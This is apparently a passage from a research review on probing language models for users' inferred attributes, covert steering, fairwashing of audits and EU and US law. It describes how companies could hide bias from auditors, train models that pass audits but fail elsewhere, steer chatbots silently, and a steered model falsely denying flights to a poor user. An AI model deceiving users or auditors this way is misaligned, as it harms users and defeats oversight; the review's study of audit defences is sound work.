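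Some of the models in *Reading Between the Prompts* avoided stating attributes that probes could read from their representations, so a model that declines to answer may still encode the answer. Someone who wants to learn the attribute can use a probe, but they can also give the same text to a different model. The probe is mainly useful for finding out what this particular model has inferred, perhaps because its answers depend on that inference.

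**Vectors without the text.** The argument is weakest when someone has a vector but not the text it came from, as with the recipients of the exported hospital vectors discussed earlier. Companies that personalise answers have a reason to keep such vectors. *UPSHIFT* (2026) derives a steering direction for each user from their past feedback and applies it to later conversations. *VISTA* (2026) infers a user's values from a few survey answers and turns those values into a steering vector. Both aim to give people answers they prefer.

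According to Mireshghallah and Li, Anthropic's September 2025 policy was to delete ordinary chats after 30 days for consumers who had opted out of training. If a company deletes a chat on schedule but keeps a vector of this kind derived from it, anyone who obtains the vector may still be able to infer attributes that the deleted text would have revealed. Interpreting the vector normally requires labelled examples from the same model, but Holmov and colleagues found that models represent users in partly compatible ways. When they rotated user vectors from one model to fit another, the second model switched to the first model's guess in 53% to 54% of the cases where the two had disagreed, compared with 30% for a random rotation.

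An operator can already tell a chatbot to offer expensive products to wealthy users, but an employee, auditor or court could find that written instruction. Steering leaves no written instruction to find. With *UPSHIFT*, for example, the prompt doesn't need to contain the old conversations or a description of the user. A company could use the same mechanism to make a chatbot treat a customer as wealthy or poor, or as a man or a woman, much as the autoencoder described earlier converts biographies.

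Changing what a model infers about its user can be effective but imprecise. Holmov and colleagues compressed these inferences into a vector of 128 numbers and learned where to write it back into the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing this vector changed 78% of the model's answers about the chosen attribute, compared with 21% when they steered the ordinary representation with the same strength. On average, it also changed 37% of the answers about the twelve other attributes. An operator who changed the model's assumption about a user's income this way might unintentionally change its assumptions about their education or politics too. The researchers warn that others could misuse their method for profiling and say nobody should use the vectors to make decisions about individuals.

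The marginal-risk argument is therefore convincing when applied to an outsider who wants to profile or identify people from what they post. It is much less convincing when applied to a company that runs its own model, keeps a vector for every user and can steer the model internally without leaving a written instruction. Restricting research on probes would do little to stop the outsider, while rules about stored vectors and records of steering would address the risk from the company more directly.

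### Targeting with vectors in practice

Companies already use vectors to decide what people see. *Async Learned User Embeddings for Ads Delivery Optimization* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers at Meta, describes a method for learning vectors for billions of users each day from their activity. The method then links users with similar vectors in a graph to improve ad delivery.

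This is targeting at a very large scale. Unlike the misuse discussed here, it uses vectors from a recommendation system rather than a chatbot's user model, and it doesn't involve locating a sensitive attribute. Ads can still reach one gender or ethnic group more than another, because users who behave similarly may also share a gender or ethnicity.

The chatbot studies in this section are experiments, prototypes or audits. None documents a company locating a sensitive attribute inside a chatbot and using it against users. Silent steering of this kind would be hard to detect from outside, so the lack of a documented case here is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

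### Defences against inference

People who post online can't control which model someone will use to infer their attributes, but they can edit their text to make this harder. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines two ways of doing so. The first finds the words that most influence a model's guess, has a model explain step by step how it reached the guess, and rewrites the revealing passages. The second adds a short string to the end of the text, which makes a model decline requests to infer an attribute.

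On open models, the combination reduced inference accuracy from around 50% to below 5%. Some models follow instructions so readily that they answer anyway. For these, the researchers developed a different string that leads to a wrong answer, such as "male" for a woman. Finding either string requires access to a model's output probabilities, so only the rewriting can be used on closed models, where it reduced accuracy more than earlier rewriting methods did.

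The cues can remain in the text even when accuracy falls below 5%. Random guessing is right half the time for an attribute with two values, so accuracy can fall that low only if the model declines to answer or answers wrongly. The added string leaves the rest of the text unchanged, so a classifier that counts words would probably still work. The rewriting has a smaller effect but protects more broadly, because the cues it removes are no longer there for any person, classifier or probe to use.

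Developers can also tell their models not to guess users' demographics. Panda and colleagues found that telling models to abstain when the evidence is insufficient substantially reduced demographic guesses without retraining. Such instructions govern what the model writes, so they may not change its representations or any effect these have on its advice. When Neplenbroek and colleagues told models not to base their advice on any characteristics of the user, the instruction worked only for political questions.

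Steering can also protect users. *Reading Between the Prompts* used the weights of its probes to move the model's internal representation towards the identity the user had stated, which countered the effect of stereotypes. The same kind of operation made LLaMa2Chat deny that direct flights existed. Steering towards a stated identity helps only users who have stated one, which some may prefer not to do.

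A simpler proposal from the TalkTuner workshop is to show users the traits a system has inferred about them. People could then correct mistakes and notice when an answer depends on their apparent income. But a dashboard shows only the attributes its designers chose to include, and users can't tell whether the company also reads others.

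## Appearing fair to an auditor without being fair

Fairwashing means making a system appear fair to an auditor or the public when it is not. According to the review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), in 2019 the term meant building a stand-in for an unfair model. The stand-in makes nearly the same predictions, but its explanations look fair. Researchers now also use the term when a company gives auditors different answers from the ones ordinary users get.

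### Correction and concealment

The hiring correction by Karvonen and Marks moves the model's internal representation of every résumé to the midpoint between male and female. The same edit corrects the system if an employer applies it to all applications, but is fairwashing if the employer switches it on only for an auditor's test cases. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about methods that change a model's answers. Finding the fewest changes that make an audit look fair is the same mathematical problem as repairing an unfair model, but a repair also changes the answers for the people the system judges.

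An auditor therefore has to check both whether the answers are fair and whether real applicants would get the same ones. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) recommends testing these separately, because discrimination and its concealment call for different legal responses. A system can be unfair without anyone having fairwashed it, for example when an employer erases gender to correct a gap, retrains the classifier and doesn't notice that the gap has returned.

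### What knowledge of internals adds

To even out acceptance rates in an audit, a company has to know which group each test case belongs to. The cases often reveal this by stating the group or including first names. If the auditor has removed such details, the company may still be able to infer the group with a probe on the model's representations.

A company that knows which probe the auditor will use, and at which layer, can make that probe fail while leaving the attribute readable to other probes. It could then mislead people by truthfully reporting a score of 0.5, which LEACE guarantees for linear probes on the data it was fitted to. Auditors can guard against this by keeping their probes and test cases private.

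These researchers cite simpler documented incidents. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to find scam ads in its public ad library, ran the same searches and deleted what it found. Other researchers found that TikTok's official data interface differed from its public one during the 2024 European elections, though this doesn't by itself prove intent. Neither incident involved a sensitive attribute located inside a model, and the studies below don't report one that did. Their evidence comes from proofs and simulations in which researchers play both the company and the auditor.

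### Comparing answers with independent knowledge

An auditor who sees only the answers a company chooses to give can't detect well-prepared fairwashing. If some set of answers would pass the fairness test, the company can give those answers. The 2023 study proves this and proposes a second source of answers the company doesn't control, such as the interface that ordinary users see.

The two sources rarely match perfectly. User data may lack gender, for example, so the auditor has to guess it from first names. In a simulation on census data, these guesses were right 94.2% of the time. With 127 comparisons out of 750 queries, the auditor detected manipulation 70% of the time. An honest company would produce about 7 mismatches in 127 comparisons, because 5.8% of the guesses are wrong. A company that falsified a tenth of its answers would produce about 19.

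The error rate has to come from an independent source, such as a census. A company that supplied the rate itself could exaggerate it and present false answers as bad guesses.

The 2025 study on prior knowledge covers auditors who have no second source but know something about the task. An auditor of a content filter might have a private collection of correctly labelled posts. If the company's answers disagree with too many of the labels, the auditor suspects manipulation. The researchers assume the worst case, in which the company recognises the audit and sees all the questions before answering. They also assume that an honest model always stays within the permitted number of disagreements, so the test never accuses an honest company.

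A standard known to the company provably offers no protection, because the company can choose answers that meet it and also look fair. Labels that the auditor keeps private help, but the auditor has to tolerate some wrong answers because unmanipulated models also make mistakes. Suppose an audit covers 500 men and 500 women and tolerates 180 wrong answers. A company whose model makes 150 mistakes can add 30 deliberate ones, enough to close a gap of six percentage points between men and women.

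The method fails completely if the correct labels show no gap between the groups. The smallest change that makes the answers fair then also brings them closer to the labels, so the false answers look more accurate than the honest ones.

In simulations on photographs and employment data, companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. As the audit grew from 100 to 5,000 cases, the gap a company could hide shrank towards zero for smile detection, an easy task on which good models rarely disagree. In the other three tests, companies could still hide part of the gap even in the largest audits.

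### Checking the sample a company supplies

Some auditors receive a sample of the company's past decisions instead of querying the model. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a supervisory authority could tell when a company had manipulated this sample. The method assumes that the authority can see the full dataset. The authority draws many random samples of the same size and measures how far each one differs from the full data. It rejects the company's sample if that sample differs from the full data more than 95% of the random samples do.

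The researchers combined several measures of difference into seven tests and applied them to seven datasets. They measured fairness by dividing the lower group's acceptance rate by the higher group's. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and regulators often require at least 0.8. These are the highest ratios that manipulated samples reached without failing any test:

| Dataset | True ratio | Sample of 10% | Sample of 20% |
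|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Moving home | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No undetected improvement |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

In four of the seven datasets, the tests kept the ratio in manipulated samples well below the 0.8 threshold. In the other three, a company could still reach 0.8, even with the larger sample. The income and travel datasets needed little improvement to reach it. In the fraud data, only about 1% of cases are positive, so changing a few of them alters the ratio a lot.

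Manipulation is easier to detect in larger samples because large random samples differ less from the full data. Lafargue and colleagues also recommend using several tests and not letting the company choose the sample. But using more tests leads to more false accusations. If seven tests were independent and each wrongly rejected 5% of honest samples, about 30% of honest samples would fail at least one.

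Organisations could instead pool their own test cases, but one of them might be dishonest. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) simulated 20 honest auditors testing a language model that flagged comments about two religious groups at rates 23 percentage points apart. Two dishonest auditors who invented their counts were enough to make the model look fair.

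Their defence limits how many cases each auditor can add per round and gives less weight to auditors whose reports don't fit their own earlier ones. With this defence, no moderately or very unfair model passed, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. The defence relies on the company answering the auditors' questions as it would anyone else's.

### How much can change after an audit

A company can also pass an audit honestly and then deploy a different model. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, August 2026) gives lower bounds on how much unfairness the company could add without contradicting any answer it gave the auditor. The bounds apply to a single audit, after which the company may change every answer the auditor hasn't checked.

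Let $N$ be the number of people whose answers the company could change to widen the gap. These are the rejected members of the favoured group and the accepted members of the other group. If the auditor checks $B$ people and the larger group has $s_{\max}$ members, the company can always widen the gap by at least

$$\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}}$$

or by nothing if $B$ exceeds $N$.

Suppose a model accepts 600 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women, a gap of 10 points. The company could widen the gap by accepting the 400 rejected men and rejecting the 500 accepted women, so $N$ is 900. An auditor who checks 200 of these 900 people leaves the company free to change the other 700 answers. Changing them all would widen the gap by 700/1,000, or 70 points, to 80 points.

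This assumes the auditor picks exactly the people whose answers the company would want to change. A random sample of 200 would include only about 90 of them, and the gap could grow by 81 points. Verma and colleagues also consider an auditor who checks equal numbers of men and women and whose sample must show roughly the model's true gap. If the sample may be off by five points, the company can add at least 78.5 points to the gap in this example.

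These figures apply to a company that can set each person's answer separately. Real models are less flexible, because changing the answer for one person tends to change it for similar people. In experiments with logistic regression and small neural networks, the added unfairness was far below the bounds. For logistic regression on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, it was very low once the audit covered more than about 50 people. But a company could get around this limit by adding a filter that overrides the model's answers for selected people. A one-off audit is therefore weak protection unless someone also checks that the company hasn't changed the system.

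### The oblivious audit

In an ordinary audit, the company knows which answers count. According to Godinot and colleagues, hiding one percentage point of unfairness in a balanced audit of 400 people takes only two false answers. In August 2026, they proposed an oblivious audit, in which the company doesn't know which of its answers the auditor will read:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of cases, called the candidate set.
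2. The company runs its model on all of them and stores the answers. It sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, which doesn't reveal the answers but would expose any later change to them.
3. The auditor secretly picks a random sample and retrieves only those answers. The requests are encrypted, and the company computes each reply from its whole database without learning which answer the auditor wanted.
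4. The auditor calculates the gap between the groups.
5. The sample also contains a few verification cases whose real answers the auditor already knows, for instance from the company's public service. One false answer among them reveals the manipulation.

Suppose a model accepts 60% of men and 50% of women, and the auditor tolerates a gap of five points. In an ordinary audit of 200 men and 200 women, the company can pass by falsely reporting that it accepted ten more women. With a candidate set of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the company needs 50 false answers to lower the gap to five points. Even then, the gap in a secret sample of 400 will exceed five points about half the time by chance. To improve its odds, the company has to remove more of the gap, and removing all of it takes 100 false answers.

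The last column below assumes 20 verification cases, each with an 80% chance that the company fails to recognise it:

| Audit | False answers | Share of all answers | Chance of passing the fairness test | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 400 known cases | 10 | 2.5% | 100% | 33% |
| Oblivious, gap lowered to the limit | 50 | 2.5% | About 50% | 33% |
| Oblivious, gap removed | 100 | 5% | About 75% | 56% |

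A larger candidate set alone doesn't make detection more likely, because the share of false answers stays the same. Detection becomes more likely when the company falsifies more answers to protect itself against an unlucky sample. In the example, an honest company with no gap would fail about a quarter of the time too, which is a weakness of small audits.

Godinot and colleagues simulated companies that wanted to hide half of their unfairness, using candidate sets twice as large as the audit. These are some of their results with 50 verification cases:

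| Dataset and attribute | False answers, ordinary → oblivious | Detection, ordinary → oblivious |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 39 → 156 | 67.9% → 90.0% |
| COMPAS, gender | 20 → 79 | 44.0% → 68.4% |
| Credit card default, gender | 38 → 152 | 20.2% → 36.4% |
| Credit card default, marital status | 14 → 56 | 8.0% → 15.3% |
| Hate speech, language | 7 → 26 | 1.5% → 2.8% |

The number of false answers rises about fourfold. Half of that increase comes from the larger set, and the rest comes from assuming that the company removes the whole gap, although it needs to hide only half of it. The researchers' theorem gives a number of false answers that is sufficient to pass with a chosen probability, but fewer may be enough. By a rough calculation for COMPAS and race, about 94 false answers would already give the company an 80% chance of passing. The detection rate would then be about 75%, so the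 oblivious audit would still beat the ordinary one, but by a smaller margin than in the table.

Small groups remain hard to protect. In the hate speech data, the smaller group makes up 8% of the cases, so a few false answers close the gap and the auditor almost never notices them. The candidate set also has to resemble the people the system judges. The cryptography takes only about one millisecond per request for a database that could hold a million yes-or-no answers.

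### Does white-box access help?

Access to a model's internals can reveal a dependence that an ordinary audit would miss, as the white-box sensitivity audit showed. It also makes some kinds of fairwashing harder. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports a 2022 proof that a company can fairwash even when its predictions are public, if the auditor relies on explanations produced afterwards and doesn't inspect the model.

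In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho measured how much access to a model's internals helps with two auditing tasks. For each task, they trained over a thousand small classifiers and gave simulated auditors varying amounts of access.

Access to the model's internals reduced the average error in estimating the gap between two groups by only 0.01 to 0.03. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, unless the auditor's own model was very small. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between average outputs, and the auditor can see the outputs without special access.

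Access to internals mattered more for spotting false answers. In this task, a dishonest company sometimes returned the model's answer for a different person. Auditors who saw only the yes-or-no answer did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.50. The model's raw score raised this by 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output by 0.06, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. Together these gains brought the average to about 0.69, which is useful but far from reliable.

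The simulated company handed over real internals from the wrong case. Invented internals might be harder or easier to spot. The classifiers had only five inputs, so the figures may not apply to language models. Goyal and colleagues also didn't test whether internals reveal a hidden dependence on gender or race. The evidence on that question comes from steering experiments.

### Checking that the audited model is the deployed one

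A company can defeat even a perfect inspection by showing the auditor one model and using another. Cryptographic commitments can prevent this. The company publishes a value computed from its model, which doesn't reveal the model and matches no other. For each decision, it then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed model produced the answer and reveals nothing else about the model. *ZK-SR117* (2026) tested a related design for certifying fairness in lending, and the check correctly rejected a proof made for a different model.

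Making a company commit to a model doesn't help if the company has already seen the test data. It can train a model that behaves well on that data and badly on other cases, then commit to that model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) found that six of nine published certification methods were at least partly vulnerable to this. In one demonstration, a model had over 99% accuracy on the audit data and less than 30% on new data of the same kind. The attack also worked against fairness tests. The remedy is to make the company commit to its model first and then test it on new data.

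Zero-knowledge proofs still require too much computation for language models with tens of billions of parameters, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). Trusted hardware is an alternative that requires less. A protected part of the processor runs the model and signs a statement of which model it ran, so the auditor has to trust the processor's manufacturer instead of the company.

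Without such help, outsiders can only compare a service's answers with those of the model it claims to use. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that classifiers trained on the text alone were only about 50% accurate at distinguishing models from their compressed versions. The probabilities a model assigns to its words are stronger evidence, but many services don't publish them. *API-TAIL* (2026) uses only text, and looks for individual answers that would be unusual for the claimed model even after allowing for differences in settings.

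Such tests are designed to detect a different or compressed model. A company that keeps the same model but steers it along a gender direction for certain users would change far fewer answers, so the steering would probably be harder to detect. A commitment to the model's weights wouldn't reveal it, because steering leaves the weights unchanged. The commitment therefore has to cover the whole decision system, including its instructions, any erasers or steering vectors, and any filter that can override the model's answers.

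## Rules on sensitive data, access to internals and publication

Most of the tests and corrections described so far require knowing who belongs to which group. In the European Union, an organisation generally may not record people's ethnicity, religion or health without their explicit consent, even to find discrimination. Lawmakers face the same difficulty as engineers, because a company can use the labels it needs for checking its hiring model to sort applicants as well.

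### Holding sensitive labels to find bias

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), prohibits organisations from using "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories cover race and ethnicity, religious and philosophical beliefs, political views, trade union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone (listed beside the legal text in *Article 4a*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

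Gender and age are not on the list, so an employer who wants to test for gender bias needs only an ordinary legal basis, such as a legitimate interest, whereas testing for ethnic bias requires an exception. The employer still has to show that it needs the gender data. In January 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a French railway company's wish to address customers as "Monsieur" or "Madame" did not make it necessary to ask for their title.

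Article 10(5) of the 2024 AI Act contained an exception that let developers of high-risk AI systems use special categories of personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, as the EU's privacy regulators explain in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). High-risk systems include software that sorts CVs or scores loan applicants, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The exception did not cover the employers and banks that use this software, or developers of systems outside the high-risk list.

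Article 10(5) never took effect. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a set of amendments known as the AI omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports. The official text, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. It deleted Article 10(5) six days before the high-risk rules were due to start and replaced it with a wider exception, Article 4a:

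| | Article 10(5), original Act | Article 4a, current Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use sensitive data | Developers of high-risk systems | Developers and users of any AI system or model |
| Standard | Strictly necessary | Strictly necessary |
| For which biases | Those that high-risk developers have a duty to look for | The same for high-risk developers; for everyone else, biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination |
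| Start | Planned for 2 August 2026 | In force since summer 2026 |

The right to look for bias now takes effect well before any duty to do so. Developers of CV-sorting and credit-scoring systems do not have to examine their data for bias until 2 December 2027, and developers of AI in regulated products such as medical devices do not have to until 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that Article 4a creates no new obligation to test. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start are exempt from them unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

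Anyone who relies on Article 4a has to meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
2. Technical measures limit re-use and protect the data, for example by replacing names with codes (pseudonymisation).
3. Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality obligations, and the organisation documents that access.
4. No other party receives or can access the data.
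5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why using the data was strictly necessary.

The preference for synthetic data is a serious obstacle for some methods in this field. Karvonen and Marks learned their race direction from invented hiring scenarios, and it still reduced racial gaps on real résumés. A company that wants only to fit such a correction would struggle to show that it needs real applicants' ethnicity. It has a better case when it wants to know whether real applicants from different groups succeed equally often, because invented applicants may not reproduce the groups' differences in work history and college.

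The deletion rule is poorly suited to systems that keep changing. When Belrose and colleagues refitted a profession classifier after erasing gender, about two-thirds of the improvement disappeared. If the same happened with ethnicity, a company that had deleted its labels after the first correction couldn't detect the problem without collecting them again. Deleting the data also doesn't remove the fitted eraser, which works as a probe for an attribute with two groups. None of the six conditions mentions tools learned from the deleted data.

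Read literally, the ban on access by other parties also stops an outside auditor from seeing the labels. The auditor could instead send the company a test and receive only the results, but would have to trust the company to run it properly.

### Arguments over Article 4a

In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union justify the wider exception by arguing that bias also arises outside high-risk systems and through the actions of a system's users. Their example is a tool that scores applications for public permits. The EDPB and EDPS supported the extension in principle, reasoning that undetected bias may harm more people than the processing of sensitive data does, and that no list of high-risk systems can be complete. But they objected that the European Commission's draft had weakened "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The final text restores the stricter wording.

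In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a coalition including Amnesty International and Access Now opposed the change. They fear that sensitive data will become a normal part of AI development, and they consider pseudonymisation weak protection now that AI tools can re-identify people. They also warn of too little oversight, because systems outside the high-risk list are exempt from most of the AI Act's other requirements. ECNL, a coalition member, adds in its *AI Omnibus* that using sensitive data is only one of many ways to address discrimination.

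ECNL's point is correct for some tests, such as swapping the names on a résumé, which requires no information about real people. However, name swaps can miss sensitivity to other cues, and they don't measure acceptance rates in the actual applicant pool. The oversight objection is only partly convincing, because the EDPB and EDPS note that privacy regulators remain responsible for supervising this use of data. Still, a company decides for itself whether the data are strictly necessary and records its reasons, which a regulator may never read.

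Legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) makes the opposite criticism of the omnibus as a whole in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, where she argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments mostly bought time.

American lenders have long faced a similar problem. A federal rule, Regulation B, generally forbids them to ask loan applicants about race, with exceptions that include some voluntary self-tests for discrimination. US regulators have therefore estimated borrowers' race from surnames and addresses when checking for bias. This avoids collecting race labels but still involves guessing people's race, and a lender could use the same kind of inference to discriminate.

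### When an inference or a vector counts as sensitive data

A company might argue that it never collected anyone's ethnicity and only predicted it. EU law gives this argument little support. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that opinions and assessments about a person can be that person's data, so a stored guess about a user's ethnicity is personal data too. The GDPR's prohibition covers data "revealing" racial or ethnic origin, and the court has interpreted similar wording for other categories broadly:

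- In 2022 it ruled that publishing the name of an official's partner can disclose the official's sexual orientation, and so counts as processing sensitive data.
- In 2023, in a case about Meta, it ruled that records of visits to certain websites can be sensitive. It makes no difference whether the information revealed is correct or whether the company was looking for it.
- In 2024 it ruled that online orders for pharmacy medicines are health data, even if the customer only probably intends to take the medicine.

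The 2023 ruling matters for probes because many of their predictions are wrong. Suppose that 100 of a service's 10,000 users belong to an ethnic minority. A probe that correctly flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else will flag 90 members of the minority and 990 other people. Only about 8% of the flags are correct, but the company has still created 1,080 records that describe people's ethnicity, and under the ruling the probe's inaccuracy is no legal excuse.

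A vector that nobody has probed is a harder case, and none of these rulings concerned one. On the broadest reading, any vector from which someone could predict ethnicity is sensitive, whatever the company intended. The 2023 ruling also supports this reading, because the court held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the prohibition applies to the whole set. A vector mixes sensitive and ordinary information too, and the erasure experiments show how hard they are to separate.

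But the broadest reading would also make nearly every surname, postcode and essay sensitive, because they all predict ethnicity to some degree. A more workable test would be how reliably a recipient could infer the attribute. The pooled hospital vectors that Liu and colleagues studied revealed nearly every patient's sex but were much less reliable for race. Vectors computed from hospital notes probably count as health data anyway, but a difference that large could matter for vectors from job applications.

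Whether a vector is personal data can depend on who holds it. In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. A hospital that keeps the key linking vectors to patients holds personal data, but the same vectors may not be personal data for a research partner without the key, unless it can match them to its own records. Such matching is becoming easier, as shown by the AI agents that identified pseudonymous forum users.

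Regulators have disagreed about whether models themselves contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that language models do not store such data. The EDPB took a more cautious view in December 2024, considering a model trained on personal data anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data, directly or through queries, is insignificant.

A single attribute direction is less closely tied to any individual because it summarises the difference between groups. The GDPR probably doesn't restrict publishing a direction learned from thousands of people, but it does apply to using that direction to classify a person.

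### The pending GDPR reform

A separate proposal, often called the data omnibus, would change the GDPR. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026. Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, and the two sides will then negotiate. The current GDPR still applies in the meantime.

The European Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that pseudonymised data could more often fall outside the law. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), the member states decided to leave the definition formally unchanged but add new rules on pseudonymisation. The states would also allow companies to train AI on personal data on the basis of a legitimate interest, though individuals would have the right to object.

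In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb calls this a "digital expropriation". The group argues that the new Article 88bis would presume a legitimate interest whenever a company uses personal data "in the context of AI", and that the safeguards only repeat duties already in the GDPR. Supporters want to make European companies more competitive, and the Council of the European Union (2026) describes the aim as doing so "while preserving existing policy goals and protections".

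Legitimate interest alone does not override the ban on using special categories of data, so another part of the Commission's proposal could matter more for vectors. Bird & Bird's *AI Act 2.0* describes an exemption for "residual" special-category data that remain despite a company's efforts to avoid them. If lawmakers keep this exemption, a company could argue that the ethnicity encoded in its vectors is residual. That argument would be reasonable if the company had tested its vectors and tried to erase ethnicity from them, but much weaker if it had trained a probe to read it.

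### Acting on an inference under EU law

The AI Act prohibits AI systems that use people's biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban has applied since February 2025. It doesn't list gender, age or health, so a system that predicts gender from faces is outside the ban, although it may be high-risk.

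The categorisation ban also does not normally cover text. The Act defines biometric data, such as facial images, as the result of technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The European Commission's guidelines on the separate ban on emotion recognition at work treat how a person types as biometric, but not what they write. By the same logic, a probe that infers race from a résumé is outside the categorisation ban, while one that infers race from the sound of a user's voice could fall under it. A probe that uses writing style is a less clear case because style is arguably a behavioural characteristic, but the guidelines' distinction suggests that the ban does not cover it either.

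Under EU discrimination law, an employer who rejects applicants because they are women is discriminating, whether it learned their gender from a form, a first name or a probe. Accuracy is not a defence either. In 2011 the Court of Justice struck down an exception that had let insurers use sound statistics to charge women and men different premiums. A company that guesses a person's group wrongly may still be liable. In a 2015 case about electricity meters in a mainly Roma district of a Bulgarian town, the court held that a shopkeeper there who was not Roma could also suffer discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin.

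Inferred income gets less protection, because EU discrimination directives don't cover it. TalkTuner falsely told an apparently poor user that no direct flights existed. A travel company whose chatbot did the same could violate consumer law by misleading customers. If the chatbot only listed the cheap flights first, the company would probably break no rule against discrimination. The AI Act does prohibit exploiting people's social or economic situation, but only where this distorts their behaviour in a way that causes significant harm.

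The EU's Digital Services Act has a more specific rule for advertising. It forbids online platforms from using special categories of data to profile people for targeted ads. Under the court's broad reading, the ban could cover inferred ethnicity, but again not gender.

### Acting on an inference under US law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids US employers to treat people differently because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It also covers disparate impact, where a neutral practice disadvantages a group without sufficient business justification. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The order left the statute unchanged, so rejected applicants can still sue.

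Title VII also limits how employers may correct bias. Since 1991 it has prohibited them from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race or sex. The variant of LEACE that uses each person's label subtracts one amount from women's representations and another from men's. If the output were a test score, this would closely resemble the prohibited adjustment. Ordinary LEACE and the midpoint edit are easier to defend because they apply the same formula to everyone and don't need the applicant's label. But they still change each person's representation according to how male or female the résumé appears, and it is unclear how a court would treat that.

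White and male applicants have the same protection. The Supreme Court confirmed in June 2025 that they don't face a higher standard of proof. This matters because most of the recent models Gao and colleagues tested favoured Black names over White ones.

States and cities have added their own rules for hiring:

| Place | In effect since | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | July 2023 | Employers may use automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has tested them within the past year and the results are public |
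| California | October 2025 | Employment discrimination rules explicitly cover automated systems and proxies; employers keep records for four years |
| Illinois | January 2026 | Employers may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or use zip codes as a proxy for a protected group |
| Texas | January 2026 | Nobody may develop or use AI with the intent to discriminate illegally; unequal effects alone do not prove intent |

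An employer whose model disadvantages a group through an unnoticed proxy could violate the Illinois law but not the Texas one, while a manager who deliberately sorts applicants with a gender probe would violate both. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but postponed it the following year. In December 2025 the president issued an order criticising the Colorado law and directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

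New York's audits measure only outcomes. If a tool selects 60% of men and 50% of women, the auditor divides 50 by 60 and publishes an impact ratio of 0.83. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require the auditor to examine the model's internals or check how often a name changes a decision. Such an audit could miss name effects that cancel out in the average, as most did when Gao and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B. Compliance has also been poor. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) found published audits from only 18 of 391 employers.

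### AI companies' usage policies

AI companies also prohibit some of these uses in their terms. OpenAI's October 2025 policies bar customers from profiling people or inferring their sensitive attributes. Meta's policy for Llama 3.1 forbids users to infer demographic or health information about individuals unless they have a legal right to do so.

Such policies are hardest to enforce on models that people can download, which are also the easiest to probe. OpenAI can monitor requests to its own service, but its customers can't normally read the model's representations. Anyone who downloads Llama can read all of its representations on a private computer without Meta being able to see it. Usage policies also don't protect people from the company that writes them, which is best placed to steer its own chatbot without leaving a written instruction. OpenAI's rule could also hinder an auditor who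 needs to infer users' ethnicity to check for bias, whereas Meta's exception allows for lawful audits.

### Who should get the tools

Publishing a general method such as LEACE carries different risks from publishing a fitted probe or eraser, because the method is a formula that anyone can reuse, while the fitted probe or eraser is a file that works at one layer of one model.

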